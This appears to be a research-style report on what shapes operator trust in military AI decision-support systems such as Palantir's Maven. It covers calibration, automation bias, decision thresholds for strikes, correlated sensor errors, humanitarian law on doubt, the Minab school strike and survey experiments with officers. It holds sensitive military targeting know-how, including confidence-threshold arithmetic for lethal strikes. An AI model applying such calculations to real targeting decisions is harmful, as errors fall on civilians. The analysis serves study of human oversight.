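# Factors That Determine Operator Trust in Military AI Decision-Support Systems

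## What is operator trust in a military AI system, and when is it justified?

A military decision-support system is software that gives a person information or recommendations and leaves the decision to that person. Some find vehicles in drone video or combine readings from many sensors on one map. Others rank targets, propose routes or suggest which unit should fire. An operator is anyone who uses the output to act or advise action, from the analyst who looks at a marked image to the commander who approves a strike. Operator trust is the operator's expectation that the system will perform as needed when failure would do harm.

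Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*, divides military AI into data analysis, autonomous systems and decision support, and argues that the potential consequences of misplaced trust increase in that order. Part of his reason is that trust accumulates. A staff that accepts a machine's plan for an operation also has to accept the processed sensor data behind it. The classes overlap, and the system used as the main example here does both data analysis and decision support.

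### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is a software platform built by the US company Palantir for the Pentagon. It came out of Project Maven, a programme that began in 2017 to apply AI to drone footage. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) dates the first field use of the programme's detection algorithms to December 2017, in Iraq, Syria and Somalia. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began. Allies are buying it too, including Poland, which signed a contract in November (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

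The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The US command for the Middle East connected 179 data sources to the platform in 2024, and the number has grown since. The inputs include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Computer-vision models, which learn to recognise objects from labelled images, search the video and draw a yellow box around each potential target. Analysts review these detections. A user can select one, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike, and watches its effects through the same feeds.

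*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can also use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Anthropic's Claude was the first model to do this work. In 2026, the Pentagon barred Anthropic in a dispute over permitted uses and turned to other suppliers. The change matters to operators because months of experience with one model are weak evidence about its replacement.

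People make decisions at several points along this chain. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) follows the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps as it developed the system through a series of exercises. Intelligence analysts review the images that the software highlights and judge whether it has labeled each object correctly. Other staff choose among the lawful targets, and the chain of command approves or refuses the strike. If the strike is approved, a unit fires and analysts assess the damage. The commander who approves the strike may never look at the original image. He relies on the software and on an analyst's earlier decision to rely on it.

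With roughly 20 people, the corps matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had used more than 2,000. Army leaders hoped to go further and make a thousand targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared that load evenly, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time, or less from each person if two had to review it. Operators cannot examine every output closely at that pace, so they must know which ones need a closer look.

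### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude that researchers define in slightly different ways. In *Trusted Partners*, a study of military human-machine teams, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) define it as confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to accomplish defined tasks. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) emphasizes a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. These definitions are compatible, because an expectation about a machine becomes trust when the person has something to lose if the expectation is wrong.

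Reliance is whether the operator follows, checks or rejects an output. Trustworthiness is how well the system actually performs under stated conditions, so it can change when the conditions do, even if the system stays the same. Soldiers in Probasco's study noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather shifted. They trusted it less in those conditions and worked with the developers to improve it.

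Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness in the situation at hand. A person's level of trust alone therefore doesn't show whether that trust is calibrated, a point that *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) makes against studies that report only high or low trust scores. High trust in a good system and low trust in a bad one are both well calibrated.

An operator's trust can match a system's trustworthiness by luck. Suppose an analyst trusts a detector because the vendor's demonstration impressed him. His trust may be right in clear weather, but he will trust the detector just as much in fog, even if it performs worse there. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) sets out a stricter condition from older research on automation, under which trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness *causes* it. This is a better test of whether trust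 is justified because it depends on what would happen to the operator's trust if performance fell.

Miscalibrated trust can lead to two errors, automation bias and algorithm aversion. Automation bias means following an output when available evidence shows it to be wrong, or failing to act because the system gave no alert. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) calls these errors of commission and omission. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an output although it is right or more reliable than the alternative. The paper found West Point cadets better calibrated than a comparable sample of the public. It treats the two errors as distinct, since a person free of automation bias need not be averse to algorithms. It also holds that a person with high automation bias cannot also be highly averse to algorithms, but this is true only of a person's general tendency. Over a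 series of cases, the same operator can follow many wrong outputs and reject many right ones.

### The four outcomes of advice

Advice can be right or wrong, and the operator can follow or reject it, which gives four outcomes. Suppose a detector labels 100 vehicles as military or civilian and gets 80 right. An operator who rejects a label adopts the other one. The figures below are invented for illustration.

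| Outcome | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 76 | 64 |
| Right advice rejected | 4 | 16 |
| Wrong advice followed | 4 | 16 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 16 | 4 |
| **Advice followed in all** | **80** | **80** |
| **Correct final decisions** | **92** | **68** |

Both operators follow the system 80 times in 100, so measuring average reliance does not distinguish them. But A follows 95 per cent of the right labels and only 20 per cent of the wrong ones, while B follows 80 per cent of each, which is no better than rejecting labels at random. Someone who accepted every label would be correct 80 times, more often than B.

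The relation holds generally. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are right and *r* the share that the operator follows. Let *d* stand for discrimination, the rate of following right outputs minus the rate of following wrong ones. The share of correct final decisions is then

(1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*r* + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*d*.

With *p* and *r* both at 0.8, this comes to 0.68 + 0.32*d*. Operator A, with a *d* of 0.75, reaches 0.92, while B, with a *d* of zero, stays at 0.68. Telling B to trust the system more would raise *r* and could lift the result to 0.80 at best. To exceed 0.80, B needs a way to tell good outputs from bad ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also separates these two problems. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker facing the same task, and divides their shortfall into a loss from relying too much or too little and a loss from failing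 to tell the signals apart.

The formula also shows where average scores mislead. If the system is right 99 times in 100, an operator who never questions it scores 99 per cent but catches none of its errors. The score also counts a mistaken strike on a civilian vehicle the same as a missed truck.

The table also doesn't show whether the advice changed Operator A's decisions, since A may have already reached the same answers alone on those 76 right labels. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced a measure that records the operator's own judgment before the advice arrives. It covers only disagreements, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts by who was right at the start and whether the person switched. Suppose an operator disagrees with the system 25 times and the system is right in 15 of them. If the operator switches in 12 of those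 15, "relative AI reliance" is 0.8. If the operator holds firm in 4 of the other 10, "relative self-reliance" is 0.4. This operator accepts correction well but also gives up six sound judgments.

But the measure leaves out cases in which the person and the machine agreed from the start, including those in which both were wrong. This omission is serious for targeting, because an analyst and a detector that work from the same outdated map will tend to make the same mistake.

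### Measuring trust and reliance

The most common way to measure trust is with a questionnaire, in which people mark how far they agree with statements about a system. A sound questionnaire takes work to build. To test a scale of how satisfying users find a system's explanations, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, had 35 practitioners judge whether each item was essential, checked whether the answers were consistent with one another, and asked eight volunteers to rate good and deliberately poor explanations. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the poor ones 30.00, but with so few raters, this large difference was only marginally significant. Such tests can show that a scale measures a feeling consistently, but not whether that feeling matches the system's performance.

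Reliance, by contrast, is observable. Researchers count how often people agree with the advice (the agreement fraction) and how often they change their first answer after seeing it (the switch fraction). To judge whether the reliance was appropriate, researchers must also know which advice was right. Checking is a separate behaviour, which includes whether the operator opens the raw image, how long he looks at it, and whether he asks for a second sensor. It deserves more attention in military studies than agreement does, because an operator can stop checking long before a wrong output leads him to make a visible error. Konaev and her co-authors also describe physiological measures, such as recordings of brain activity that track anxiety and vigilance, though these measure trust only indirectly.

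*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour. Twenty used the two-step method, in which people answer alone, then see the advice and give a final answer. Twenty used novices. Both facts limit how far the results apply to an army. A Maven analyst watching live video sees the yellow box and the vehicle at the same time, so the analyst makes no unaided first judgment to compare with the final one.

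The same review warns that stated trust does not reveal whether people rely on a system appropriately. There are several reasons for this.

- People may rate a system highly because it tends to agree with them, which is no sign that they can catch its errors.
- They may distrust a system and still have to use it. A soldier whose unit has replaced its old procedure with a new platform has little choice, whatever he writes on a form.
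- A questionnaire usually asks about the system as a whole, while decision support calls for a fresh judgment in each case. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) contrasts this with delegated tasks such as self-driving, where the user chooses whether to trust the system at all.

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* points out that experimenters measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, by varying how good the system is and watching what users do. Much of what the literature reports as trust is therefore reliance.

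### What trust depends on

Konaev and her co-authors group the influences on trust into the human, the machine and the interaction between them. For decision support in combat, it helps to divide them further into the system, the operator, the task, the data supply and the institution.

Trust depends on the system's accuracy, the kinds of error it makes and how clearly it shows its own uncertainty. It also depends on the operator's training, past use and general disposition to trust machines, and on the task's difficulty, the time available and the consequences of a mistake. Disposition is hard to characterise. Konaev et al. cite a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70 per cent of respondents in China said they trusted AI, against 25 per cent in the United States, yet in an earlier study of attitudes to robots the American participants were the most positive.

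Data supply should be considered separately because an algorithm can work perfectly and still give wrong results if its inputs are bad. Al-Monitor (2026) quotes the AI policy specialist Aalok Mehta, who describes Maven as "essentially an overlay" on sensor feeds and intelligence, so its output is only as good as those sources. Klare reports that, according to a preliminary US military assessment of the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, intelligence maps failed to show that the building had long since passed to civilian use. An operator cannot directly see that kind of fault on a screen that looks clean and current.

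Opinions differ most on how much the institution matters. One view is that trust is an expectation about performance, earned by building a better system. Konaev and her co-authors found that US defence research leaned this way, with few programmes studying trust directly and most trying to build it in through features such as transparency and robustness. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, accept the definition but deny that performance is enough. They name five points at which trust can fail: the decision to use AI for the purpose, the data, the processing, the output, and the organisation around it. They argue that the five multiply, so zero trust at any one point means zero overall. The multiplication is only a metaphor, and people do keep using systems whose data they doubt, but the paper is right to warn that a better algorithm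 will not make up for a distrusted data feed.

Their most telling case, which involves no AI, is the French Army's introduction of machines to pack parachutes. The parachute regiments lost confidence, and the army restored it by requiring the machine's supervisor to jump with a parachute picked at random from those the machine had packed. The rule didn't change the machine's design, but it gave the supervisor a strong reason to keep the machine working, and the soldiers could see that.

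Accountability of this sort can justify trust because it bears on how well the system will perform. Command culture can also raise trust for reasons unrelated to performance, as when a senior officer champions a platform and his staff stop questioning it. The two kinds of trust would look the same on a questionnaire, so researchers would have to let the system's performance drop and see whether the operators noticed.

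## How does the cost of a mistake set the confidence needed to act?

An operator who is 90 per cent sure that a vehicle is a rocket launcher may be sure enough to send a drone for a closer look but not to destroy it, because a mistaken strike does far more harm than a wasted flight. Decision theory accounts for this difference with an action threshold, the lowest probability of being right at which acting is better than not acting.

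### The action threshold

Suppose a system reports a target and the report has probability *p* of being right. Let C_FP be the cost of acting on a false positive, such as a strike on a civilian vehicle, and let C_FN be the cost of failing to act on a real target. An operator who acts does harm only if the target is not real, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. An operator who holds back pays only if the target is real, so the expected cost of holding back is *p* × C_FN. Acting is at least as good as holding back when

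(1 − *p*) × C_FP ≤ *p* × C_FN.

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a commander judges a wrongful strike to be 19 times as bad as a missed target, the confidence needed to strike is 19 / (19 + 1), or 0.95. At that threshold, he accepts one wrongful strike for every 19 correct ones. If he judges a wrongful strike to be 38 times as bad, the threshold rises only to about 0.97, but the share of wrongful strikes he will accept falls by almost half.

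Air defence can reverse the ratio. When a ship's crew sees an object that may be an incoming missile, firing at a decoy would waste an interceptor, but failing to fire at a missile could kill them. If they judge the miss to be 19 times as bad as the wasted shot, the threshold is 0.05, and they should fire at some objects that are probably harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the threshold for automated classifiers and gives a civilian parallel, in which a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. But the threshold stays low only while a false positive does little harm. If the object could be an airliner, and the crew judge shooting one down to be as bad as losing the ship, the threshold rises to 0.5.

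The costs can be in any unit, not only money, because multiplying both by the same number doesn't change the threshold. But both must be measured from the same baseline, as Elkan shows. If a planner counts missing a launcher as a loss of 1 and also counts destroying it as a gain of 1, he has counted the launcher twice, and his threshold drops from 0.95 to about 0.90 even though his values haven't changed.

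Officers' stated demand for 95 per cent precision, which the next section takes up, is different from a threshold of 0.95. Precision is the share of all alerts that are right, while the threshold applies to each alert separately. A set of alerts can have 95 per cent precision and still include some with no more than a 50 per cent chance of being right.

### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

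To use the threshold, an operator needs the probability that a particular alert is right, which a detector's accuracy figures do not give. Suppose a detector has 95 per cent sensitivity, meaning that it flags 95 per cent of real targets, and 95 per cent specificity, meaning that it leaves 95 per cent of other objects unflagged. It scans 100,000 objects, of which 2 per cent are real targets. It flags 1,900 of the 2,000 targets, but it also flags 5 per cent of the other 98,000 objects, or 4,900 false alarms. Only 1,900 of its 6,800 alerts are right, or about 28 per cent.

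The base rate, the share of scanned objects that are real targets, is so low here that false alarms outnumber true ones. More evidence can make up for this. The table shows the effect of keeping only the objects that a second sensor, and then a third, also flags. Each added sensor is as accurate as the first, and its errors are independent of the others'.

| Sensors that all flag the object | Real targets left | Other objects left | Share that are real |
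|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,900 | 4,900 | 28% |
| Two | 1,805 | 245 | 88% |
| Three | 1,715 | 12 | 99% |

Before any alert, the odds that an object is a real target are 2 to 98. A real target is 19 times as likely as another object to set off an alert (95 per cent against 5 per cent), so each independent alert multiplies the odds by 19. An operator with a threshold of 0.95 should not strike after one alert or even two. The ship's crew, with a threshold of 0.05, should fire after the first if the base rate is the same.

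Requiring three alerts raises the number of missed targets from 100 to 285. The operator must also account for sensors that disagree. If two sensors flag an object and a third, equally good sensor does not, the third cancels one of the alerts and the probability falls back to 28 per cent.

Base rates also differ between the test range and the battlefield. Elkan proves a formula for correcting a probability when the base rate changes. It is equivalent to multiplying the odds by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old. Suppose half the images used to tune a detector showed real targets, and on those images a displayed "95 per cent" was right 95 per cent of the time. In a district where 2 per cent of objects are targets, the same display would be right about 28 per cent of the time. The correction assumes that targets and civilian objects look the same in both places, which an enemy who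 uses camouflage will try to prevent. A later section covers whether an operator can believe a stated probability at all.

### Sources that share one data feed

The increase from 28 to 88 per cent assumes that the two sensors' errors are independent, so that when the first mistakes a bus for a launcher, the second still has only a 5 per cent chance of making the same mistake. Two algorithms that analyse the same video do not meet this condition, because whatever made the bus look like a launcher affects both.

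If the second algorithm simply repeats the first, its alert leaves the probability at 28 per cent. If it confirms 95 per cent of the real targets but also repeats half of the first algorithm's false alarms, the probability rises to only 42 per cent. An operator who treats the two as independent will believe it is 88 per cent. Elkan describes the same fault in a common type of classifier that treats each piece of evidence as independent, so its probabilities are too close to 0 or 1.

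Something similar seems to have happened before the Minab school strike, which killed at least 157 people. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites press reports indicating that concerns about the school's classification in a US military target database went back years, but that nobody updated the entry. In Woodcock and Dorsey's account, AI carried the faulty intelligence into operational decisions faster and on a larger scale, but did not necessarily create it. Any number of tools or analysts could have agreed about the building if they had all relied on the old entry. A recent satellite image would have provided the independent second source that the arithmetic requires.

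Operators can test whether screens that agree are independent by asking what single fault could make all of them wrong, rather than by counting them. Common faults of this kind are an old map, wrong coordinates, a camera with a poor view, or one person's wrong label that every later system copied.

### When another check is worth the delay

Besides acting or holding back, the operator can usually look again. The value of another look is the expected cost of the best decision now minus the expected cost of the best decision after the result comes in. That value is zero if no possible result would change the decision. Another look is worthwhile if its value exceeds the cost of waiting.

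In the earlier example, two sensors have flagged an object that has an 88 per cent chance of being a real target. If a missed target counts as a loss of 1 and a wrongful strike as a loss of 19, the expected loss is about 2.27 from striking now and 0.88 from holding back, so without further evidence the operator should hold. If the operator waits for a third independent sensor and strikes only if it confirms the target, the expected loss falls to 0.16, which is 0.72 less than from holding back. The vehicle may drive away in the meantime, but that is not a reason to skip the check, because the operator would not have struck at 88 per cent anyway.

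After three alerts, the operator is 99.3 per cent confident and would strike at once, so delay could now lose him a target. Striking immediately has an expected cost of 0.135. A fourth check would reduce this to 0.056 if the object stayed put. With these figures, checking first is better only if the chance of the object leaving is below about 8 per cent. The chance may well be higher for a truck beside a road, but not for a building.

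Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat a patient or order a test first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) replaces the single threshold with two. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. If each check in the strike example is a tenth as bad as a missed target, the operator should hold below about 0.55, check between 0.55 and 0.99, and strike above that. The original threshold of 0.95 is correct only when the operator cannot check, so an operator who is 96 per cent sure and able to check should do so before striking.

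A rule that considers only one further test can stop testing too early. When the probability is 28 per cent, one more alert would raise it to 88 per cent, still short of the 95 per cent needed to strike. Two further checks could justify a strike, and the prospect of making both is worth about 0.22 of a missed target, before subtracting the drawbacks of checking. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* identifies another reason why the standard calculation leads to too little testing. The calculation treats a test result as a fixed yes or no, although many tests give a score, and the best cut-off for that score depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. Object detectors also give scores, so a staff that judges a second look by one published accuracy figure will undervalue it if the operator could adjust the cut-off to suit the case.

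What a force loses by waiting can depend on the tempo it sets for itself as well as on the enemy. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that US forces engaged about 5,000 targets in 96 hours early in the war with Iran. At that pace, each check holds up the next target in the queue, so delay seems harmful even when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for decades. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that the friction planners want to remove is the time people use to verify, doubt and make legal assessments.

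### The legal rules on doubt and precautions

The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 50 requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52 applies a similar presumption to objects that normally serve civilian purposes and names schools and houses as examples. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one.

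None of these articles states the required certainty as a number. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) traces the drafting and finds that the delegates left the required level unsettled. Speculation is not enough to justify an attack, but states have always attacked some targets despite some doubt. Governments have described the required level in words instead. Under the British manual, a person gets the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial", and this rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan worked to "reasonable certainty", while a stricter 2013 US policy required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields.

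Guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, quoted by Schmitt and Schauss, comes closest to the logic of the threshold. Under this guidance, the acceptable level of doubt should depend on the intelligence available, the urgency of the situation, and the harm that a wrong decision would do to the attacker's own forces or to protected people and objects. Harm to the attacker's own forces corresponds to C_FN, harm to protected people and objects corresponds to C_FP, and urgency corresponds to the cost of waiting.

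The United States is not a party to the protocol, and the Pentagon long denied in its Law of War Manual that the rules on doubt bound all states as customary law. In July 2023 it revised the manual to recognise a legal duty to presume that people and objects are civilian "unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives". The update also added a subsection on feasible precautions to verify targets, according to Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*.

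Some military lawyers objected to the change. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) argues that it could endanger both groups. In the Lieber Institute's *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, a former legal adviser writes that targeting almost always involves some doubt. He argues that Pentagon lawyers must now tell commanders to presume civilian status without being able to say how much certainty would overcome that presumption, a problem he never faced. The Department of Defense maintained that commanders could still act quickly on a good-faith assessment of the information available. That protects a commander who had no time to learn more, but it is a weaker answer when the commander had time and did not use it.

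The Minab strike tests the duty to verify because the site was fixed and had been a school for years. Orenstein's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited*, 2026) concludes that approving a strike on a fixed site without current, verified intelligence, in an area the attacker could observe, violates Article 57 in its own right. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that targeting platforms have functions that flag old data and prompt further verification, so if the system did run on outdated data, the failure to configure those functions was itself a breach. That would extend the duty from the officer who approves a strike to the staff who set up the software months before. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* reports that internal US investigations attributed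 the misidentification to human error and not to the technology, but it doubts that the two can be separated when software shapes how people process intelligence.

An operator who weighs the harm of a mistake against the burden of another check may stop checking once he is 99 per cent sure. The duty to verify in Article 57 is stricter, because it requires any feasible check, however confident he already is. Even a correctly identified target may be unlawful to strike, because the law also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

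### Can lives go on one cost scale?

Many people will object that the formula should never have been applied to lives. They will say that no unit can measure both a dead child and a surviving rocket launcher, so the ratio of 19 to 1 is invented. They will also object on moral grounds that deliberate attacks on civilians are prohibited, and that merely giving civilian deaths a large weight in the formula suggests a large enough military gain could justify such an attack.

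An absolute prohibition on risk would also fit the formula. It would make the cost of a wrongful strike infinite and the threshold 1, so nobody could attack anything, because certainty is never available. In practice armies do attack, and the law permits them to do so with some doubt. A commander who will strike at 95 per cent confidence but not at 90 has implicitly set a ratio between the cost of a wrongful strike and the cost of failing to strike, whether or not he writes it down.

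Writing a confidence threshold as a number can reveal an uncomfortable judgment about how bad each mistake is. Schmitt and Schauss describe a scale that the law professor Geoffrey Corn borrowed from US rules on police searches. For civilians who take a direct part in hostilities, he suggests a standard like "preponderance", which in ordinary legal use means more likely than not. As a threshold for action, that is just over 0.5, which implies that wrongly killing a civilian is hardly worse than sparing a fighter. The word "preponderance" does not make that implication obvious. Corn chose the standard by legal analogy, not by weighing the two mistakes, and may well reject that reading.

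The reply does not answer every objection. Another scholar they discuss, Adil Haque, requires an attacker to have a reasonable belief that a person is a lawful target, based on evidence that clearly favours that conclusion and is weighty enough to support any belief at all. Beyond that minimum, the certainty he requires varies with the consequences. A reasonable belief might be enough to attack an insurgent leader when waiting is impossible, while an attack on a minor administrator might need near-certainty. The formula does not require weighty evidence. Suppose 96 of every 100 vehicles on a road are military. Before anyone has looked at it, each vehicle has a 96 per cent chance of being a target and passes a threshold of 0.95. On Haque's test, an attacker who knows only that figure has no adequate basis for a belief about any particular vehicle. Including the value of checking in the calculation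 would usually favour a quick look, but this does not help when no look is possible. A force that accepts Haque's view would need a minimum standard of evidence as well as a threshold.

Schmitt and Schauss use formulae but warn against treating them as mechanical rules for deciding whom to attack. The same caution applies to the action threshold. A government cannot use it to work out how much worse a wrongful strike is than a missed target, or who should have the authority to decide. But if commanders state that ratio before an operation, others can challenge it while there is still time to change it. They can also estimate how many wrongful strikes to expect. If a force approved 5,000 strikes, each at exactly 95 per cent confidence, it should expect about 250 of them to hit something that was not a military target.

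## How do operators react to errors of different kinds and severity?

The action threshold weights each kind of error by the harm it causes. Operators may weigh errors quite differently, and only experiments can show how. In October 2023, Lushenko ran the most detailed experiment on senior officers, a survey of students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the military draws its generals and admirals (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026).

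### Which features make officers trust a system

Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war against a peer adversary and rated each from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Nine features varied at random across the descriptions: platform, purpose, precision, degree of human control, civilian deaths, soldiers saved, contribution to the mission, regulation, and which other country used the technology. Because the features varied independently, Lushenko could estimate each one's effect separately. In a summary for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he reports a sample of nearly 100 officers and over 800 ratings.

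The table gives the main effects, with trust rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Feature | Compared with | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level of civilian deaths | 0–2 deaths | −0.31 |
| Full autonomy | Control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| Use for intelligence collection | Use for strikes | +0.07 |
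| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |

Civilian deaths had the largest effect, lowering trust by 0.31, or about one and a quarter points on the original five-point scale. The size of each effect depends on the range tested, so this doesn't show that officers care three times as much about deaths as about precision. The casualty scale ran from almost no deaths to a heavy toll, while the precision scale started at "moderate", so nobody rated a truly inaccurate system. Most of the gain from precision came between substantial and maximum. Average trust was 0.59 at moderate precision, 0.62 at substantial and 0.70 at maximum.

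One officer asked for "precision above 95 percent accuracy" in strike systems with no human to hold accountable. This was a single respondent's demand, not a standard the profession has agreed on. It also sets no limit on missed targets. A detector that flags 100 objects, 95 of them real, has 95 percent precision even if it misses another 1,905 targets.

Officers trusted shared control most. They gave lower ratings to full autonomy, especially for strikes, and to AI that a human operated manually. They also trusted AI more when it saved soldiers, though Lushenko found that trust depended more on civilian deaths. One officer would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many US soldiers.

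The effect of regulation is harder to interpret. Average trust was 0.67 under international regulation and 0.66 under US regulation, so officers seem to have cared more that rules existed than who made them, although Lushenko emphasizes international regulation. He also found higher trust among officers who endorsed congressional approval of AI, though the evidence for this was weaker. He suggests that political approval may help shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong. If so, part of the added trust is unrelated to the system's performance.

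In November 2023 Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares university students to become officers. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did, and they were more willing to work with systems that produced more false positives, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. Cadets may consider a false positive less serious relative to a missed opportunity, which would give them a lower action threshold. Or they may be more tolerant because they have not yet seen what a false positive does. The two groups differ in age, rank and experience, so we can't tell from the surveys which difference matters.

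Both surveys measured stated trust in hypothetical systems. Lushenko presents the officers' answers as evidence about strategic decisions, but the scenario described a generic "new AI-enabled military technology". In his summary, he applies the same answers to the battlefield. He notes that a questionnaire cannot reproduce the sleep loss and anxiety of a crisis.

### False alarms and misses

Precision reflects false positives but not false negatives. Researchers who study warning systems call these errors false alarms and misses, and have long held that the two harm operators' behaviour in different ways. After many false alarms, operators ignore alerts or respond to them slowly. After misses, they still respond to alerts but stop assuming that no alert means there is nothing to find. They go back to watching the raw video themselves, which takes their attention away from other tasks.

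*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports two experiments based on this distinction. Participants guided a simulated drone through a mission while searching for targets and monitoring the aircraft's systems. Dixon and Wickens use "compliance" for acting on alerts and "reliance" for assuming nothing is wrong when there is no alert, although "reliance" in its wider sense covers both.

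A simple calculation shows why both reactions can be sensible. The detector in the earlier example scans 100,000 objects, 2,000 of them real targets. Suppose its developers can change the score at which it raises an alert. The middle row repeats the earlier figures. The other two rows are invented, with the detector's quality kept about the same at each setting.

| Setting | Alerts | Alerts that are right | Targets missed | Objects classified correctly |
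|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 21,580 | 9% | 20 | 80% |
| Middle | 6,800 | 28% | 100 | 95% |
| Strict | 1,890 | 74% | 600 | 99% |

An operator who uses the sensitive setting soon learns that about ten in eleven alerts are false. At the strict setting, most alerts are worth acting on, but 30 per cent of targets trigger no alert, so an operator who must not miss a launcher has good reason to keep watching the video. The strict setting also has the highest overall accuracy, but a vendor who reports only that figure leaves out the information needed to predict what habits operators will form.

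*Shoulda, Coulda, Woulda*, Dreslin and Baweja's review of trust in human and machine teammates, cites work from 2004 in which false alarms lowered people's overall trust in a machine more than misses did. This is probably because false alarms are easier to notice. An operator who checks an alert and finds no target knows at once that the system was wrong, but he learns of a miss only if the target turns up some other way. Where misses are hard to discover, trust can stay high because operators don't know about them.

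*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Kocielnik and colleagues suggesting that people's tolerance of false alarms depends heavily on how harmful they think it would be to ignore one. A missile-warning crew may therefore tolerate a false-alarm rate that would lead a strike cell to switch the software off.

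### How often errors happen and how much harm they do

An operator who loses trust in a system during combat may be reacting to the number of errors it made or to the damage those errors did. To tell which, an experimenter has to vary one and hold the other fixed.

Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, varied the error rate of the software that operators used. In an hour-long simulation, 22 US Army drone operators searched for a high-value target while the software alerted them to enemy armoured personnel carriers. For half the operators, the software was 90 per cent accurate and 10 per cent of its alerts were false. For the other half, it was 70 per cent accurate and 30 per cent of its alerts were false. All the operators had to look at the reported location and confirm or deny that a vehicle was there.

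Afterwards, the two groups answered two standard trust questionnaires similarly. Their scores differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations, while earlier studies had led the researchers to expect a difference of a full standard deviation. This result is surprising because meta-analyses that Wilson and colleagues cite found that a machine's performance is among the strongest influences on trust.

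The null result doesn't prove that reliability is unimportant to soldiers, because the pandemic cut recruitment from a planned 34 operators to 22. With that sample, the study had about a 60 per cent chance of detecting even the large effect the researchers expected. Answers to some individual questions did differ. For example, operators with the better software were more inclined to believe it over their own judgement when unsure. But a few such differences can arise by chance when a questionnaire has many questions.

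Fatigue may also have mattered. Most sessions began at about six in the evening, after a duty day of more than 12 hours. The gap in trust between the two groups was about 0.4 points among the least tired operators and 5.0 among the most tired. Wilson and colleagues suggest that tired operators have less effort to spare for monitoring software and so become more sensitive to its failures. With only 22 people divided into six groups, the effect of fatigue remains a hypothesis to be tested.

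The false alarms in this experiment did almost no harm. Each made the operator look at a patch of ground with no vehicle on it, and nobody fired. If the software raised ten alerts in the hour, one group would get one false alarm and the other three. That difference may well matter little to operators who have to check alerts anyway.

A larger civilian experiment did find a weak effect of error frequency. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that drew ten diagrams and got one, three or five of them wrong. Participants could then bid for the right to use the tool on a new task that paid 50 cents if the tool succeeded. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

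Someone who took the observed success rates at face value would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Actual bids fell by 6 cents, while the expected payment fell by 20. People therefore reacted in the right direction but much less than the evidence warranted, although they also had to write the tool's instructions and may have doubted their own skill.

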